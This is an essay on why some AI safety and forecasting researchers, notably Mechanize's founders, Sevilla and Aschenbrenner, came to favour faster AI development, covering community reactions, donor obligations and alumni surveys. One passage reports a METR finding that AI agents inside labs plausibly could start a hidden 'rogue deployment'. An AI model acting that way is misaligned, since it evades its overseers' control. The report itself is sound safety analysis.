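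Disclosure helps with some of this. A forecaster could state, next to each forecast, which AI assets they own, roughly what share of their wealth these make up, and whether they profit from a rise or a fall. Readers could then compare the forecast with those of people who own nothing similar. Form 13F filings are a poor substitute. Managers have 45 days after a quarter ends to file, so the public learned about the fund's September holdings in mid-November, after the October crash, and still couldn't tell whether the fund had sold them before the crash.

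Even when forecasters disclose their investments, readers can't tell how far those investments have changed a forecast, and they never see the essays that an investor decides not to write. Publishing probabilities with dates attached helps more than disclosure, because people can score them whatever the forecaster's motive. Nobody can score advice on questions such as whether governments should allow a pause, so the only complete remedy there is for the adviser to sell the shares.

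## How did the safety community react, and was an obligation broken?

Critics of Mechanize objected to its founders' financial stake. They also objected because the three had worked for an organisation funded by safety donors, and then announced in April 2025 that they would speed up the technology those donors were worried about.

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, replied to Besiroglu on X, "You are a traitor" (quoted in Dyos, 2025, *A tech founder is getting skewered online*). Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the forecasting site where Besiroglu and Barnett used to work, was sad rather than angry. He had "huge respect" for the founders' work at Epoch AI, but he expected the automation of most labour to be a huge loss for most people and to help bring about runaway growth in AI's abilities.

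The announcement was also awkward for the founders' former colleagues at Epoch AI. A TechCrunch report, *Famed AI researcher launches controversial startup to replace all human workers everywhere* (2025), quotes a director there who joked about getting "a comms crisis" as a birthday present. Epoch AI was known for judging AI companies' claims about their models impartially, and it had already had to explain its dealings with OpenAI, which used the FrontierMath benchmark to present its o3 model. One person on X took the launch as near-confirmation that Epoch AI's research had been feeding into the leading laboratories' work, but the founders' move to a new company doesn't show what their earlier research was for.

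Kulveit's more specific objection was about the risk of gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over the work that made others need them. He thought that automating the economy as soon as possible without an answer to this was as unwise as rushing to superintelligence without a plan for alignment.

*You Better Mechanize* records the view of Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, that members of the safety community were very good at finding sources of power over AI, such as tests of the most worrying abilities, and that this repeatedly led people to grab them. Four months earlier, Ngo had written that publishing such tests and drawing laboratories' attention to them looked very much like what someone would do to speed up AI research. If he is right, Mechanize is partly a result of how the safety community chose to work, and calling the founders traitors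 doesn't address that.

Not everyone in the field was hostile. Ó hÉigeartaigh, the critic of AI race talk, hoped that Mechanize would push the industry towards specialised AI and away from general superintelligence. Ngo replied that he had hardly ever heard a company pitch a less specialised product. Ngo seems to have been right, since the founders had said they wanted AI that could handle long tasks without clear criteria for success, coordinate with others and change its priorities when something went wrong.

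### Had the founders ever been on the other side?

Besiroglu and his co-founders could only have betrayed the AI safety community if they had belonged to it, and Besiroglu told Ngo that they had not. Ngo still thought they had benefited enough from the community for his criticism to stand, but agreed that they were a less central example than he had first suggested.

Tao Lin, who had talked to all three over several years, said they had discussed safety in good faith but had never seemed opposed to acceleration or especially in favour of safety. "I don't feel betrayed," Lin wrote, adding that they had been allies in one context but no longer were. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, disagreed. He thought they had clearly presented themselves as caring about safety, and he quoted a statement from three months earlier that AI risks were worth investigating and preparing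 for.

However, Sevilla, who didn't leave to found Mechanize, wrote that statement. The statement is also compatible with supporting acceleration, since a person can take a risk seriously and still think delay would do more harm.

The launch set off a long argument on the EA Forum. Defenders said anyone who had paid attention should have known what the founders thought. One pointed to the podcast Barnett and Erdil recorded for Epoch AI, and thought that by its last hour or so the two were close to openly mocking the usual arguments for AI risk. On this view, critics had assumed that people who did useful work for the safety community must agree with it.

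That defence is strongest for Barnett, who had been publishing his disagreements under his own name since 2023. It is weaker for Epoch AI, which had sought money and staff from effective altruists without any disclaimer.

Jeroen W, in *Jeroen W's Shortform*, feared "another situation like Anthropic", in which people connected to effective altruism start a company that ends up making AI more capable. But Anthropic's founders presented their company as a way to make AI safer, so critics can ask whether it has kept to that, whereas the Mechanize founders said from the first day that they wanted full automation as soon as possible.

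### An investor's defence

One of the company's investors disclosed the stake when joining the argument on the EA Forum. The investor thought people distinguished too simply between capabilities and alignment, since most of the forum's users happily used ChatGPT or Claude without thinking that these put anyone in much danger. The investor was far more worried about laboratories trying to build geniuses in a data centre than about AI that was useful in ordinary jobs. The investor also said the founders, especially Barnett, had engaged with the arguments about AI risk more than most people.

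This was a reasonable defence of the company described in the launch announcement, but it became harder to maintain once Mechanize chose its first product. Leong (2025), in *Chris Leong's Quick takes*, had already criticised the launch, and when Mechanize turned to software engineering, Leong called it "even more irresponsible than we previously thought". Someone else asked the investor for their view now that the company's work would also help to produce the geniuses, but the investor did not answer in the thread.

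A reply to Leong defended the choice on the grounds that, if a software-only singularity is unlikely, automating programming is not especially dangerous, because programming is just a large and growing part of what employers spend on office work. This is consistent with what the founders believe. But it also means that the investor's distinction between useful AI and dangerous AI holds only if the founders' forecast is right, and Erdil himself later gave the fast scenario a one-in-five chance.

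Marcus Abramovitch has invested in Mechanize and worked there. He considers that work "very important" for AI safety but says he can't talk about it much, and without more detail, nobody outside the company can tell whether he is right. He thinks the probability of doom is fairly low but still counts AI risk among the most important things to work on.

A description of Abramovitch's achievements credited him with nudging Erdil to start Mechanize. Abramovitch denied this, saying Erdil was already doing it. He said he invested because he expected a good return, that the founders had no trouble raising money, and that his share only replaced part of another investor's. He had since given about $450,000 to animal welfare in five months, and would have given less without the investment. If other investors really were eager to take his place, his money probably made little difference to Mechanize.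 This defence is less convincing for his work there, because the company presumably hired him for something it wanted done.

### What Sevilla said he believed

Sevilla was more open to criticism than the founders because he still ran the organisation that safety donors were funding. He said he had tried to be open about his growing scepticism of AI risk, but that he often changed his mind and explaining every change took time.

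Although he favoured faster development on balance, he worried about power ending up in too few hands and about gradual disempowerment. He wasn't very concerned about a violent AI takeover. He insisted that these views were his own, not those of his staff or of Epoch AI, and he thought that a range of opinions made the organisation better at working out what would happen.

Some people read his comments as a sign that he was about to join Mechanize. He said he was staying at Epoch AI and had turned down chances to work at major AI laboratories because he thought Epoch AI's work did more good.

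Sevilla's concern about gradual disempowerment is in some tension with his support for speed, because faster automation leaves less time to prepare for that danger. Kulveit attacked Mechanize over the same danger. Sevilla could hold both views if he thought people could prepare quickly, or if he gave enough weight to the lives faster medical progress might save. *You Better Mechanize* portrays him sympathetically, as someone who cares about safety and sees that a person can want to move both quickly and safely.

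### The charge of selfishness

Most of the anger at Sevilla was over the word "selfishly", which he had used to describe his wish for his family and friends to benefit from AI. One critic treated this as a confession. Another said people were disappointed in his values, because caring equally about everyone's welfare is central to effective altruism.

Sevilla answered that he was frustrated by the expectation that he should pretend not to put the people closest to him first. He thought putting them first was normal and didn't stop him caring about everybody else. Jeff Kaufman, a longtime effective altruist, defended him. Kaufman wrote that effective altruists think most people favour those close to them far too much, but that he couldn't recall any arguing that people should care no more for loved ones than for strangers.

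A more careful critic argued that the problem was Sevilla's job. A member of parliament can love her mother more than anyone else's, but shouldn't give her mother's interests extra weight when voting on a pension bill. People who work on AI may also be imposing risks on others without their consent, so perhaps they have a similar duty.

A defender replied that nothing Epoch AI did could help Sevilla's relatives in particular. If AI cures heart disease, everyone benefits, so his reason for wanting speed is that he cares about people alive now. Politicians often say they want a better world for their children, and voters don't treat that as corruption.

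The critic reasonably replied that someone who thinks mostly of elderly parents will favour a faster schedule than someone who counts everybody equally. But the critic accepted that family circumstances can also lead someone to favour a slower one. A researcher with a new baby and no living parents might give too little weight to old people who don't have time to wait, yet few people would call that researcher selfish for wanting AI to slow down.

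The accusation therefore explains very little. The people who attacked his motives mostly disagreed with him about how dangerous AI is and how much future generations matter. One of them did argue on his terms, saying that if he loved his family, he should want superintelligence delayed for at least a few years. Whether that is right depends on how much safer a few years would make it, which is far more useful to debate than his motives.

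### Does a safety donor's money bind the person who receives it?

One participant in the EA Forum discussion said that breaking a specific commitment would be wrong whichever side it helped, but saw no convincing sign that Epoch AI or the founders had done so. If no promise was broken, the argument that they had an obligation has to rest on what donors could reasonably have expected.

The best version of that case concerned money Epoch AI hadn't yet spent. In February 2023 it was raising funds to last until September 2025, so in 2025 it could still have been spending donations made when its leaders held different views. Suppose a donor gives $3 million for three years' work, and after two years the organisation's director stops believing in the cause. The first $2 million has paid for work the donor wanted. If the donor wouldn't give the remaining $1 million to the organisation as it is now,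 there is a fair argument for returning it or passing it to another group.

A progressive campaign group that becomes moderate clearly shouldn't spend progressives' money on its new politics. But Epoch AI produced measurements and forecasts, and a director who becomes less afraid of AI can still count chips the same way. Epoch AI would owe donors a refund if the change in views had changed its work, or if it had led them to believe that its staff shared their fears. Nobody showed that the work had changed. The second condition is harder to settle, because it depends on what Epoch AI told each donor. A foundation that employs specialists to question applicants is also better placed to find out what staff believe than someone who read an appeal on a forum and gave $500.

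Under a strict refund rule, an honest change of mind could cost an organisation a third of its budget, so its director would have a strong reason to keep quiet about it. Sevilla got into trouble largely because he said what he thought. One commenter asked whether 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists, should refund its donors because it had decided to focus on AI. Few charities could plan anything if donors could reclaim old gifts after every change of direction.

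Shorter grants would limit the problem, but they have drawbacks. After FTX collapsed, many effective altruists concluded that charities needed enough money in reserve to survive the loss of a donor. A group that has to ask for money every six months may also start telling its funder what the funder wants to hear, which is especially harmful if the group makes forecasts.

The founders' obligations were different, because donors gave the money to Epoch AI, which paid the founders for their work. An employee who does the job and then leaves doesn't usually owe the employer's donors anything, unless they take property with them. Habryka wondered whether Mechanize would have had to pay Epoch AI for using its benchmarks. Mechanize was as free as anyone else to use published research, but it would have needed permission to use unpublished tests or code, and probably should have paid for them. A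 critic presumed that Mechanize would build on Epoch AI's tests, but offered no evidence.

Barnett had already left Epoch AI when the founders announced Mechanize, but Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay for "another month or so", according to Dyos. Most employers would regard this as an ordinary notice period, but it meant that for a few weeks two people would be working for a nonprofit while preparing to run a company that might want to use its work. Someone else should therefore have made any decisions about what the company could have.

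### A duty to one's allies

Some critics thought that people who benefit from safety funding should avoid doing things on their own that most well-informed people in the field consider harmful. There is a good reason for a rule like this. Suppose 20 researchers could each take a step that would in fact do harm, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly believing it would do good. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is:

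1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

Even if each researcher is right 95% of the time, the most mistaken one decides for everybody. Bostrom and two colleagues called this the unilateralist's curse.

The rule would prevent a minority from acting even when the minority was right, and a small field whose members read one another's work can easily be wrong together. The commenter who raised the issue didn't think the duty was absolute. The curse matters most when one person's action is enough to cause the harm, and Aguirre pointed out that many of the world's biggest companies were already trying to automate labour.

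Another commenter found it strange that people expected Mechanize to make any difference, since AI start-ups announce enormous ambitions all the time and usually fail. Doubting the company's importance was sensible in April 2025, but it looks less so now that Google has hired much of its team. According to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, the recruits were to evaluate Google's models as well as develop them, so Google wanted much the same skill that had made the founders useful to safety donors.

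People also disagreed about how much to suspect the founders' motives. Leong wrote in June 2025 that money can stop people from considering obvious alternatives, even when they sincerely believe they are acting for other reasons. Leong called the circumstances suspicious but didn't claim to know that this had happened. Someone else doubted that even a person with the founders' beliefs would see Mechanize as the best way to do good, partly because it damaged cooperation with people who disagreed.

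The founders were sceptical about AI risk before they had a company to sell, so they probably didn't change their beliefs to suit the business. Money might still have affected how they acted on those beliefs, because they could have written papers or kept forecasting instead, and neither was likely to lead to a deal with Google.

### Did Open Philanthropy fund Mechanize?

After Mechanize launched, Ben Landau-Taylor joked that someone who kept getting new safety charities from Open Philanthropy was really feeding its money to start-ups. Others have made a similar claim seriously, but it is false, because Open Philanthropy funded Epoch AI, while Mechanize's money came from private investors.

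One person who had written that Open Philanthropy in effect paid for the company agreed to correct this when challenged, but still thought it very likely that grant-funded salaries had supported early work on the start-up. When they looked for evidence, they found that the founders had studied the likely effects of job automation while at Epoch AI, but found no sign that the founders had been building tools to automate jobs there. The founders' research may well have helped persuade them to start a company, but that is a normal result of funding research and doesn't make the grant an investment in the company.

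The same person's better complaint was that a funder paying for benchmarks such as FrontierMath may speed up AI even if every employee stays loyal. Before awarding the grant, the funder has to judge whether the warning a benchmark gives is worth the extra speed.

### Aschenbrenner's reception

Aschenbrenner's admirers credit him with making officials take AGI seriously, and officials did pass his essay around. Critics thought he was encouraging a dangerous race.

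The argument about donors' money hardly applies to his safety work at OpenAI, because the company paid his salary. OpenAI did accuse him of breaking an obligation, but the obligation was to the company, and the document in question was about making AGI safe and secure. A safety researcher could easily believe that he should have been more loyal to his employer without thinking he had failed the cause of AI safety.

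Many people in the safety world think his remedy would make things worse. But he still regards alignment as unsolved, so they can argue with him about how to avoid a disaster that both sides consider possible. That argument is harder to have with the Mechanize founders, who don't think the disaster is likely.

When his fund collapsed in July 2026, he had clearly let down his investors, who had given him money for a stated purpose under a contract. Most of Epoch AI's critics had a much weaker basis for claiming that Epoch had broken an obligation to them.

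### Should funders choose people more carefully?

The day after the launch, Leong suggested that organisations should be more careful about whom they hire to forecast and test AI. The suggestion was popular with other readers, who gave it a score of 65. Some on the EA Forum concluded that funders should consider the whole organisation, not only the project it wants money for. They argued that if work is equally useful to people who want to slow AI down and people who want to speed it up, a funder should find out which kind of person is doing it.

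Choosing people by their beliefs would seriously harm forecasting. If Epoch AI hired only people who feared AI, its forecasts would be less persuasive to anyone who didn't, and its staff would be less likely to notice a weak argument for danger. Sevilla makes a good case for having many views in one organisation, whatever one thinks of his own. Another commenter thought that employers who worried about defections should look less at people's philosophy and more at their motives, such as a strong attraction to money or a habit of deceiving themselves. Those are probably better warning signs, but they are much harder to detect in an interview.

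Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to regret having backed Epoch AI, since it renewed its support in 2026. Backing Mechanize didn't stop Abramovitch from running a grantmaking fund, which set out to raise an initial $2 million. *Manifund's Falcon Fund* promises to publish every grant, with the reasons for it, as it is made. Abramovitch says he doesn't regard the fund's grants as AI safety work. Even so, one reader objected to Mechanize being presented as part of a good record on safety, because the company's founders deny that misaligned AI is much of a concern.

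Written terms would probably prevent more trouble than screening people for their beliefs. A grant agreement could specify who owns unpublished benchmarks, whether departing staff may use them, and what happens to unspent money if the organisation changes its purpose. It could also require leaders to tell donors about any plan to start a company in the same field. Such terms would not have stopped Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil from leaving to automate the economy, but they would have made clear what the three were allowed to take with them.

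## How common is this turn, and why does safety and forecasting training produce it?

The available figures suggest that few safety researchers later come to favour moving faster toward AGI, though the surveys were not designed to measure this. Choosing safety researchers by their beliefs would make more sense if many of them changed their minds in this way.

Most of the figures come from MATS, a fellowship in which experienced AI safety researchers mentor newer ones for about three months. It had trained 446 people by early 2026. In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021 to summer 2023, and 72 people (46%) replied. Of these, 78% were working on alignment or on ways to control AI systems, either in a job or independently, and one person (1.4%) was working on capabilities.

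Two others who gave that answer replied too late for the statistics. Including them would raise the count to three out of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS thought this would be misleading because several other alumni who replied late would still be left out.

The true figure could be higher because the response rate was low. About 85 people didn't reply, and alumni who now build more powerful models may not want to answer a survey from a safety fellowship. If non-respondents were ten times as likely as respondents to do capabilities work, the share among all alumni would be about 8%.

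Later estimates are higher than the 2024 survey's. In the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a 2026 essay by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, a commenter who called MATS graduates "our alumni" put the ratio of safety jobs to capabilities jobs at eight to one. That means 11% of those in either kind of job worked in capabilities, compared with under 2% in the 2024 survey, a difference the commenter didn't explain. Another person looked through more than 600 profiles of people from nine fellowships and quickly estimated that 4.5%, or around 30, worked at leading laboratories outside the safety teams. That estimate depended on the person's own judgement of who worked in safety.

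A further survey in 2025 doesn't help much, because its 123 replies came mostly from the more engaged and successful alumni and the MATS data from it include no figure for capabilities work. For the most recent group, the table lists 94% of the 18 respondents under AI safety organisations and 100% under leading laboratories, so either the categories overlap almost completely or the table contains an error.

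### Why a job title isn't a belief

In the 2024 survey, one of the three alumni reported being on Anthropic's pretraining team, which does the first and largest stage of training a model. Another described their work there as "Alignment and pretraining", and the third reported working with start-ups meant to improve AI safety, according to MATS. So at least two of the three saw their jobs as partly about safety.

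Even a purely capabilities job doesn't show that someone wants AI to arrive sooner. Some people take such jobs for the pay or to learn how the best models work, and would support an immediate pause.

Classifying researchers by employer can just as easily undercount those who made this turn. In early 2024, Barnett, Besiroglu, Erdil and Sevilla worked at a research organisation with safety funding and Aschenbrenner worked on an alignment team, so a survey of employers would have missed all five.

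MATS has acknowledged the worry that programmes like its own could speed up AI by training people who end up in capabilities work. Someone in the discussion of the grantmaker's essay answered it with made-up numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 to each group, the ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1, even though half the graduates went into capabilities work. This is reassuring only if the ratio is what matters. If the danger depends on how soon AGI arrives, the 500 extra capabilities researchers could do more harm than the 500 extra safety researchers do good.

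### How many public advocates are there?

Only those five people clearly have both a documented tie to AI safety and a later public position or venture in favour of speed. Nobody keeps a list, so there are probably others. If 1,000 people have worked in the field, five would be 0.5% of them. If nine people hold such a view privately for each one who announces it, the share would be 5%. Sevilla's reception in 2025 gave people a good reason to keep quiet, so 5% isn't absurd.

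The famous cases make the turn look more common than it is because they attract more press coverage. A company that wants to automate every job gets headlines, as does a 24-year-old with a billion-dollar fund, but a researcher who joined a safety organisation in 2021 and still worries about AI risk rarely does.

The five cases also aren't independent. Four of them come from Epoch AI, where colleagues talked every day and helped choose whom to hire, so it would be more accurate to count one unusual organisation and one unusual person than five researchers who each changed sides. The reasons for the shift at Epoch AI may have little to do with safety training elsewhere.

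Some critics would count far more cases. One argued in the same discussion that efforts to recruit people to work on extreme risks had, loosely speaking, led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so had probably done more harm than good. The essay's author replied that anyone who blames those efforts for the laboratories should also credit them with the whole movement that worries about AI, and thought the world would be worse off without that movement. But this dispute is about who has sped up AI, which people can do without wanting to.

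### Older cases, and people who went the other way

The quarrel is much older than Epoch AI. In the late 2000s Ben Goertzel, who ran an AI company called Novamente, was also Director of Research at the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. Despite his title, he directed none of the institute's research except OpenCog, his own open-source AGI project, which the institute had helped to pay for.

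Goertzel's *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010) disputes the institute's claim that building advanced AGI without something like a proof of its safety will very probably end the human race. Goertzel said he had never found a clear argument for this claim, so he put one together from what people at the institute had told him. According to that argument, few of all possible minds would be friendly to people, human values are fragile enough that a mind with roughly human values might soon lose them, and an AGI might improve itself so suddenly that nobody could stop it.

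He found it reasonably plausible that few possible minds are friendly, but doubted the rest. Human values have changed a great deal over the centuries, which he took as a sign that they are robust. He expected AGI to approach the dangerous level gradually. He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe, partly because nobody can define safety precisely enough and partly because he thought any AGI running on a realistic amount of computing power would be somewhat unpredictable. He wanted people to build simple AGIs first, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study how they behaved, and then decide together whether to continue or pause.

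Barnett and his colleagues made several of the same points 15 years later, including those about gradual progress, learning from early systems and the near-inevitability of the technology. Goertzel also anticipated the argument about elderly relatives. When a commenter compared building AGI without certainty to the Holocaust, he answered that avoiding AGI over speculative fears amounted to "killing my grandma". Yet he agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity. He was already building AGI when the institute gave him his title, so its ideas didn't lead him to start.

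Eliezer Yudkowsky made the opposite turn. In *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996), then a teenager, announced a web page whose "Interim Meaning of Life" was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" By the singularity he meant the arrival of minds smarter than human ones. Yudkowsky (1998) expected such minds to be bound by whatever was truly moral, but Bostrom objected that some very intelligent people are also very wicked. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed an institution to bring the singularity about. The organisation that began the following year as the Singularity Institute is now known for warning against superintelligence.

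Yudkowsky changed his mind in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalls that he had already accepted the need to make an AI friendly, but had carried on without really believing that the future could go wrong. He had careful arguments for going at full speed and tolerating the risk of a mistake. He came to think that AGI researchers could vividly imagine a rival beating them, but not their own error killing everybody.

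Readers of that essay argued with him about racing, 16 years before *Situational Awareness*. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, thought that making AGI safe would take longer than building it, so anyone who did the safety work first was unlikely to be the first to build it. Carl Shulman, now at Aschenbrenner's fund, replied to another reader that cutting precautions to beat a more reckless rival isn't always a mistake, but that people go wrong when they use this argument "in a biased fashion".

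Daniel Kokotajlo is the most useful counterexample because he has so much in common with the Epoch AI group. He is a professional AI forecaster who worked at OpenAI, and he expects superintelligence sooner than they do. He also co-authored the AI Futures Model (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2025), which forecasts when AI will surpass people. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose his equity as a result. He has argued for caution ever since, so any explanation of why forecasters come to favour speed also has to account for why he did not.

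### Taking AGI seriously

The simplest explanation is that people who want to build AGI quickly and people who want to stop it share the unusual belief that it is possible and would change everything. Someone who thinks AGI is science fiction has no reason to hurry it or to fear it. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), a debate between Goertzel and Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, opens with Muehlhauser setting out what they agreed on. Both thought that involuntary death was bad and that technology could prevent it, that people could improve themselves by merging with machines, and that humanity was on a risky course.

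If this is right, people who favour speed should turn up wherever people take AGI seriously. Every case fits, but so do Kokotajlo and the later Yudkowsky, who take AGI seriously and oppose speed. A shared belief in AGI explains why the two sides know one another and can argue so easily, but it can't explain why a person ends up on one side rather than the other.

Their forecasts don't explain the turn either. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo both expected AGI within a few years, but Aschenbrenner wanted a race and Kokotajlo wanted caution.

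### Measuring AI

Laboratories will pay for people who can measure AI, so one would expect the turn to be most common among people who design tests. Mechanize's founders fit this pattern very well. Aschenbrenner doesn't, since he worked on supervising models at OpenAI and investors paid him for his view of the future. Sevilla had much the same skills as Mechanize's founders but stayed where he was.

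METR is a bigger difficulty. Its staff measure AI progress as closely as anybody, and in 2026 they published a report on the risks of the most advanced models, after getting access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They concluded that AI agents inside those companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026).

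Knowing how to measure AI seems to affect what people can do more than what they want. The founders of Mechanize could use their skills to start a company within months, while a philosopher with the same opinions would probably have continued writing essays.

### Distrust of stories

Perhaps forecasting attracts people who distrust stories that come without data. Forecasters work on questions that have answers, and they can't score a story about a superintelligence that behaves well until it can kill everyone. If forecasting does attract such people, we would expect forecasters to be less worried about a takeover than other people in AI safety, and to have been less worried before they started forecasting.

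Barnett and his co-founders fit this pattern closely. They complained that no observation could prove *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* wrong. Goertzel made a similar complaint, but he wasn't a forecaster and had no trend data of his own. He wanted a clear argument, as many philosophers do.

Kokotajlo doesn't fit this pattern at all. He knows the same graphs as Erdil, and his best-known work, *AI 2027*, is a story backed by calculations. Lifland and colleagues admit that forecasting superhuman AI takes a lot of guesswork, but found the numbers useful. Someone can care about data and still think the most important event of the century will have no precedent in that data.

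The founders' dislike of speculation may be sincere, but by itself it should make them unsure about abundance as well as AI takeover. No economy at the frontier of technology has ever grown by 30% a year, and the founders rely on a model to argue that one could.

### What close study does to people

Sevilla explains his own views most directly, saying that he learned more about AI and became less worried. If learning more about AI generally had this effect, the people who knew the most would be the least worried, and many of them could describe what had changed their minds.

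After the launch of Mechanize, one person on the EA Forum wrote that this turn seemed to be happening to them too. But OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had made someone else in the thread less confident that alignment would be easy. Yudkowsky also became far more frightened after thinking harder about AI for six years.

Most people may not move much. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast Cognitive Revolution, said in early 2026 that he was surprised by how little people's estimates of the risk had changed, whether they had been very worried or unworried. His guest, Ryan Kidd of MATS, agreed that language models understood human values better than people had expected, which is roughly what Barnett had learned from GPT-4. But Kidd thought that more capable systems might still develop long-term goals of their own (Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research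 Community*), and he went on training safety researchers.

An impression like Labenz's could also be misleading, because people who stop worrying often leave the field. If a tenth of researchers lost their fear and left each year, it would seem from those who remained that no one ever changed their mind. The largest survey of what shaped people's careers has the same gap. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes how Coefficient Giving's staff asked 329 people in 2023 what had led them to work, or consider working, on global catastrophic risks. A quarter named a university group among their four main influences, and 11% named Yudkowsky's writing. The survey didn't cover people who had read the same material and chosen other work.

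### Expected value

Effective altruists often decide what to do by calculating expected value. A person who trusts the result may be willing to act on it even when nearly all their colleagues disagree. That would explain some of these researchers' boldness, but not why they came to favour accelerating or racing toward AGI.

Suppose that speeding up AI does 5 units of good if all goes well and 100 units of harm if there is a takeover. Someone who puts the chance of a takeover at 1% expects:

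0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 100 = 3.95

Someone who puts it at 20% expects:

0.80 × 5 − 0.20 × 100 = −16

Both people used the same method, yet by its logic one should start a company and the other should give up a fortune to warn people about the risk. The conclusion changes at a risk of about 4.8%, so the source of each person's probability is what matters.

Sevilla's willingness to compare a 15% risk with a 1% risk over 100 years and Bostrom's work on timing are clear examples of this way of thinking. But Sevilla didn't go off on his own. Goertzel did much as he liked without any such calculation, and said he couldn't estimate the odds of a sudden jump in AI's abilities with much confidence. The young Yudkowsky was in a hurry before effective altruism existed. He later decided that he had been wrong to weigh the risk and should have refused to go on until he knew it was safe.

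### Money and status

Money seems to be a weak explanation for the turn, even though building things usually pays better than warning about them. If money were the cause, people's views should shift to suit the better-paid job at around the time they could get it. Aschenbrenner and the Mechanize founders had mostly published their views before they had anything to sell. Sevilla turned down offers from major laboratories while saying he favoured faster development, and Kokotajlo risked his equity to argue for caution.

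Plenty of people in AI safety could have earned more elsewhere. Neel Nanda, a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, told the grantmaker that he had nearly joined the trading firm Jane Street before he spent a year on safety internships. He was then offered a job at Anthropic. Safety work at a leading laboratory also pays well, so a high salary doesn't always lead people to favour acceleration.

Status depends on the audience. Yudkowsky remembered that among AGI researchers in the early 2000s, admitting "I'm not ready to write code" made a person's standing collapse. That certainly rewarded speed. In AI safety, the pressure may be against speed. *AI safety undervalues founders* criticises effective altruists and rationalists (a related community devoted to clear thinking) for admiring original research more than building companies. Barnett and his colleagues lost a lot of respect in one community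 by founding Mechanize, though they surely gained some among investors and engineers.

Incentives may still change people's views slowly, and none of these cases can rule that out. In the discussion of the grantmaker's essay, Oliver Habryka distinguished between programmes that mostly send people where incentives favour building more powerful AI and programmes that put people where their main incentive is to help others understand what is going on. Someone who spends five years among colleagues with valuable shares in an AI company might well come to see the risk as smaller, without selling out at any single moment. Surveys of where alumni work can't detect this change, because it can happen while someone stays in the same job.

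### Explaining a belief doesn't refute it

How a researcher came to hold a view doesn't determine whether it is true. Even if Barnett distrusts stories of doom because of the time he spent at a forecasting site, that doesn't affect whether GPT-4 can tell good outcomes from bad ones. Yudkowsky's disappointment with his younger self doesn't make superintelligence dangerous either. Worried researchers who got their opinions from a university reading group are in no better position than the forecasters.

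Explanations of why researchers changed their minds do matter when people treat their agreement as evidence. If four colleagues at Epoch AI reached the same conclusion separately, their agreement should count for more than if one had persuaded the other three. Such explanations also matter when outsiders can't check a claim, such as an investor's claim that a company's secret work is important for safety. But most of the arguments for acceleration are public, so people can test them.

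### Selection or persuasion?

Training may not produce the turn at all. People who were always likely to favour speed may have joined safety organisations because few other places would pay them to think about AGI. That would be selection, as opposed to persuasion, in which the work itself changes their minds.

Most of the documented cases look more like selection than persuasion. Goertzel was building AGI before he had a title at the Singularity Institute, and Aschenbrenner had argued for faster growth and worried about China before he joined OpenAI. Barnett was publishing his disagreements two years before Mechanize. Sevilla is the clearest example of someone being persuaded towards speed, and he didn't leave. But people often hold a view for years before they publish it, so Barnett could have changed his mind earlier, while he was reading the arguments he now rejects.

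Fellowships could test whether their training produces this turn by asking everyone on arrival how likely they think an AI takeover is, whether they would support a pause and whether they want AGI sooner, and then asking again each year. They would have to keep surveying people who left, and probably pay them to answer. If most of those who later favour speed had said on arrival that they wanted AGI sooner, selection would be a better explanation than training.

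A change in people's answers over time wouldn't prove that the training caused it, because anyone who follows AI for five years sees a lot of new evidence. Researchers need a comparison group, and MATS already has one among its rejected applicants. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme, around 600 reached the last stage, and about 120 received offers. Each mentor ranked applicants, so the people just above and just below the cutoff on each list should be very similar. If both groups came to favour acceleration at the same rate, the fellowship wouldn't be the cause.

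The main obstacle is that the turn is rare. Suppose researchers followed 50 applicants on each side of the admission line, and three of those who got in later favoured acceleration, compared with one of those who didn't. A gap at least that big would appear by chance about two times in five. With 500 on each side, a gap of 30 to 10 would appear by chance less than one time in 500, but several fellowships would have to pool their records for years to find that many people.
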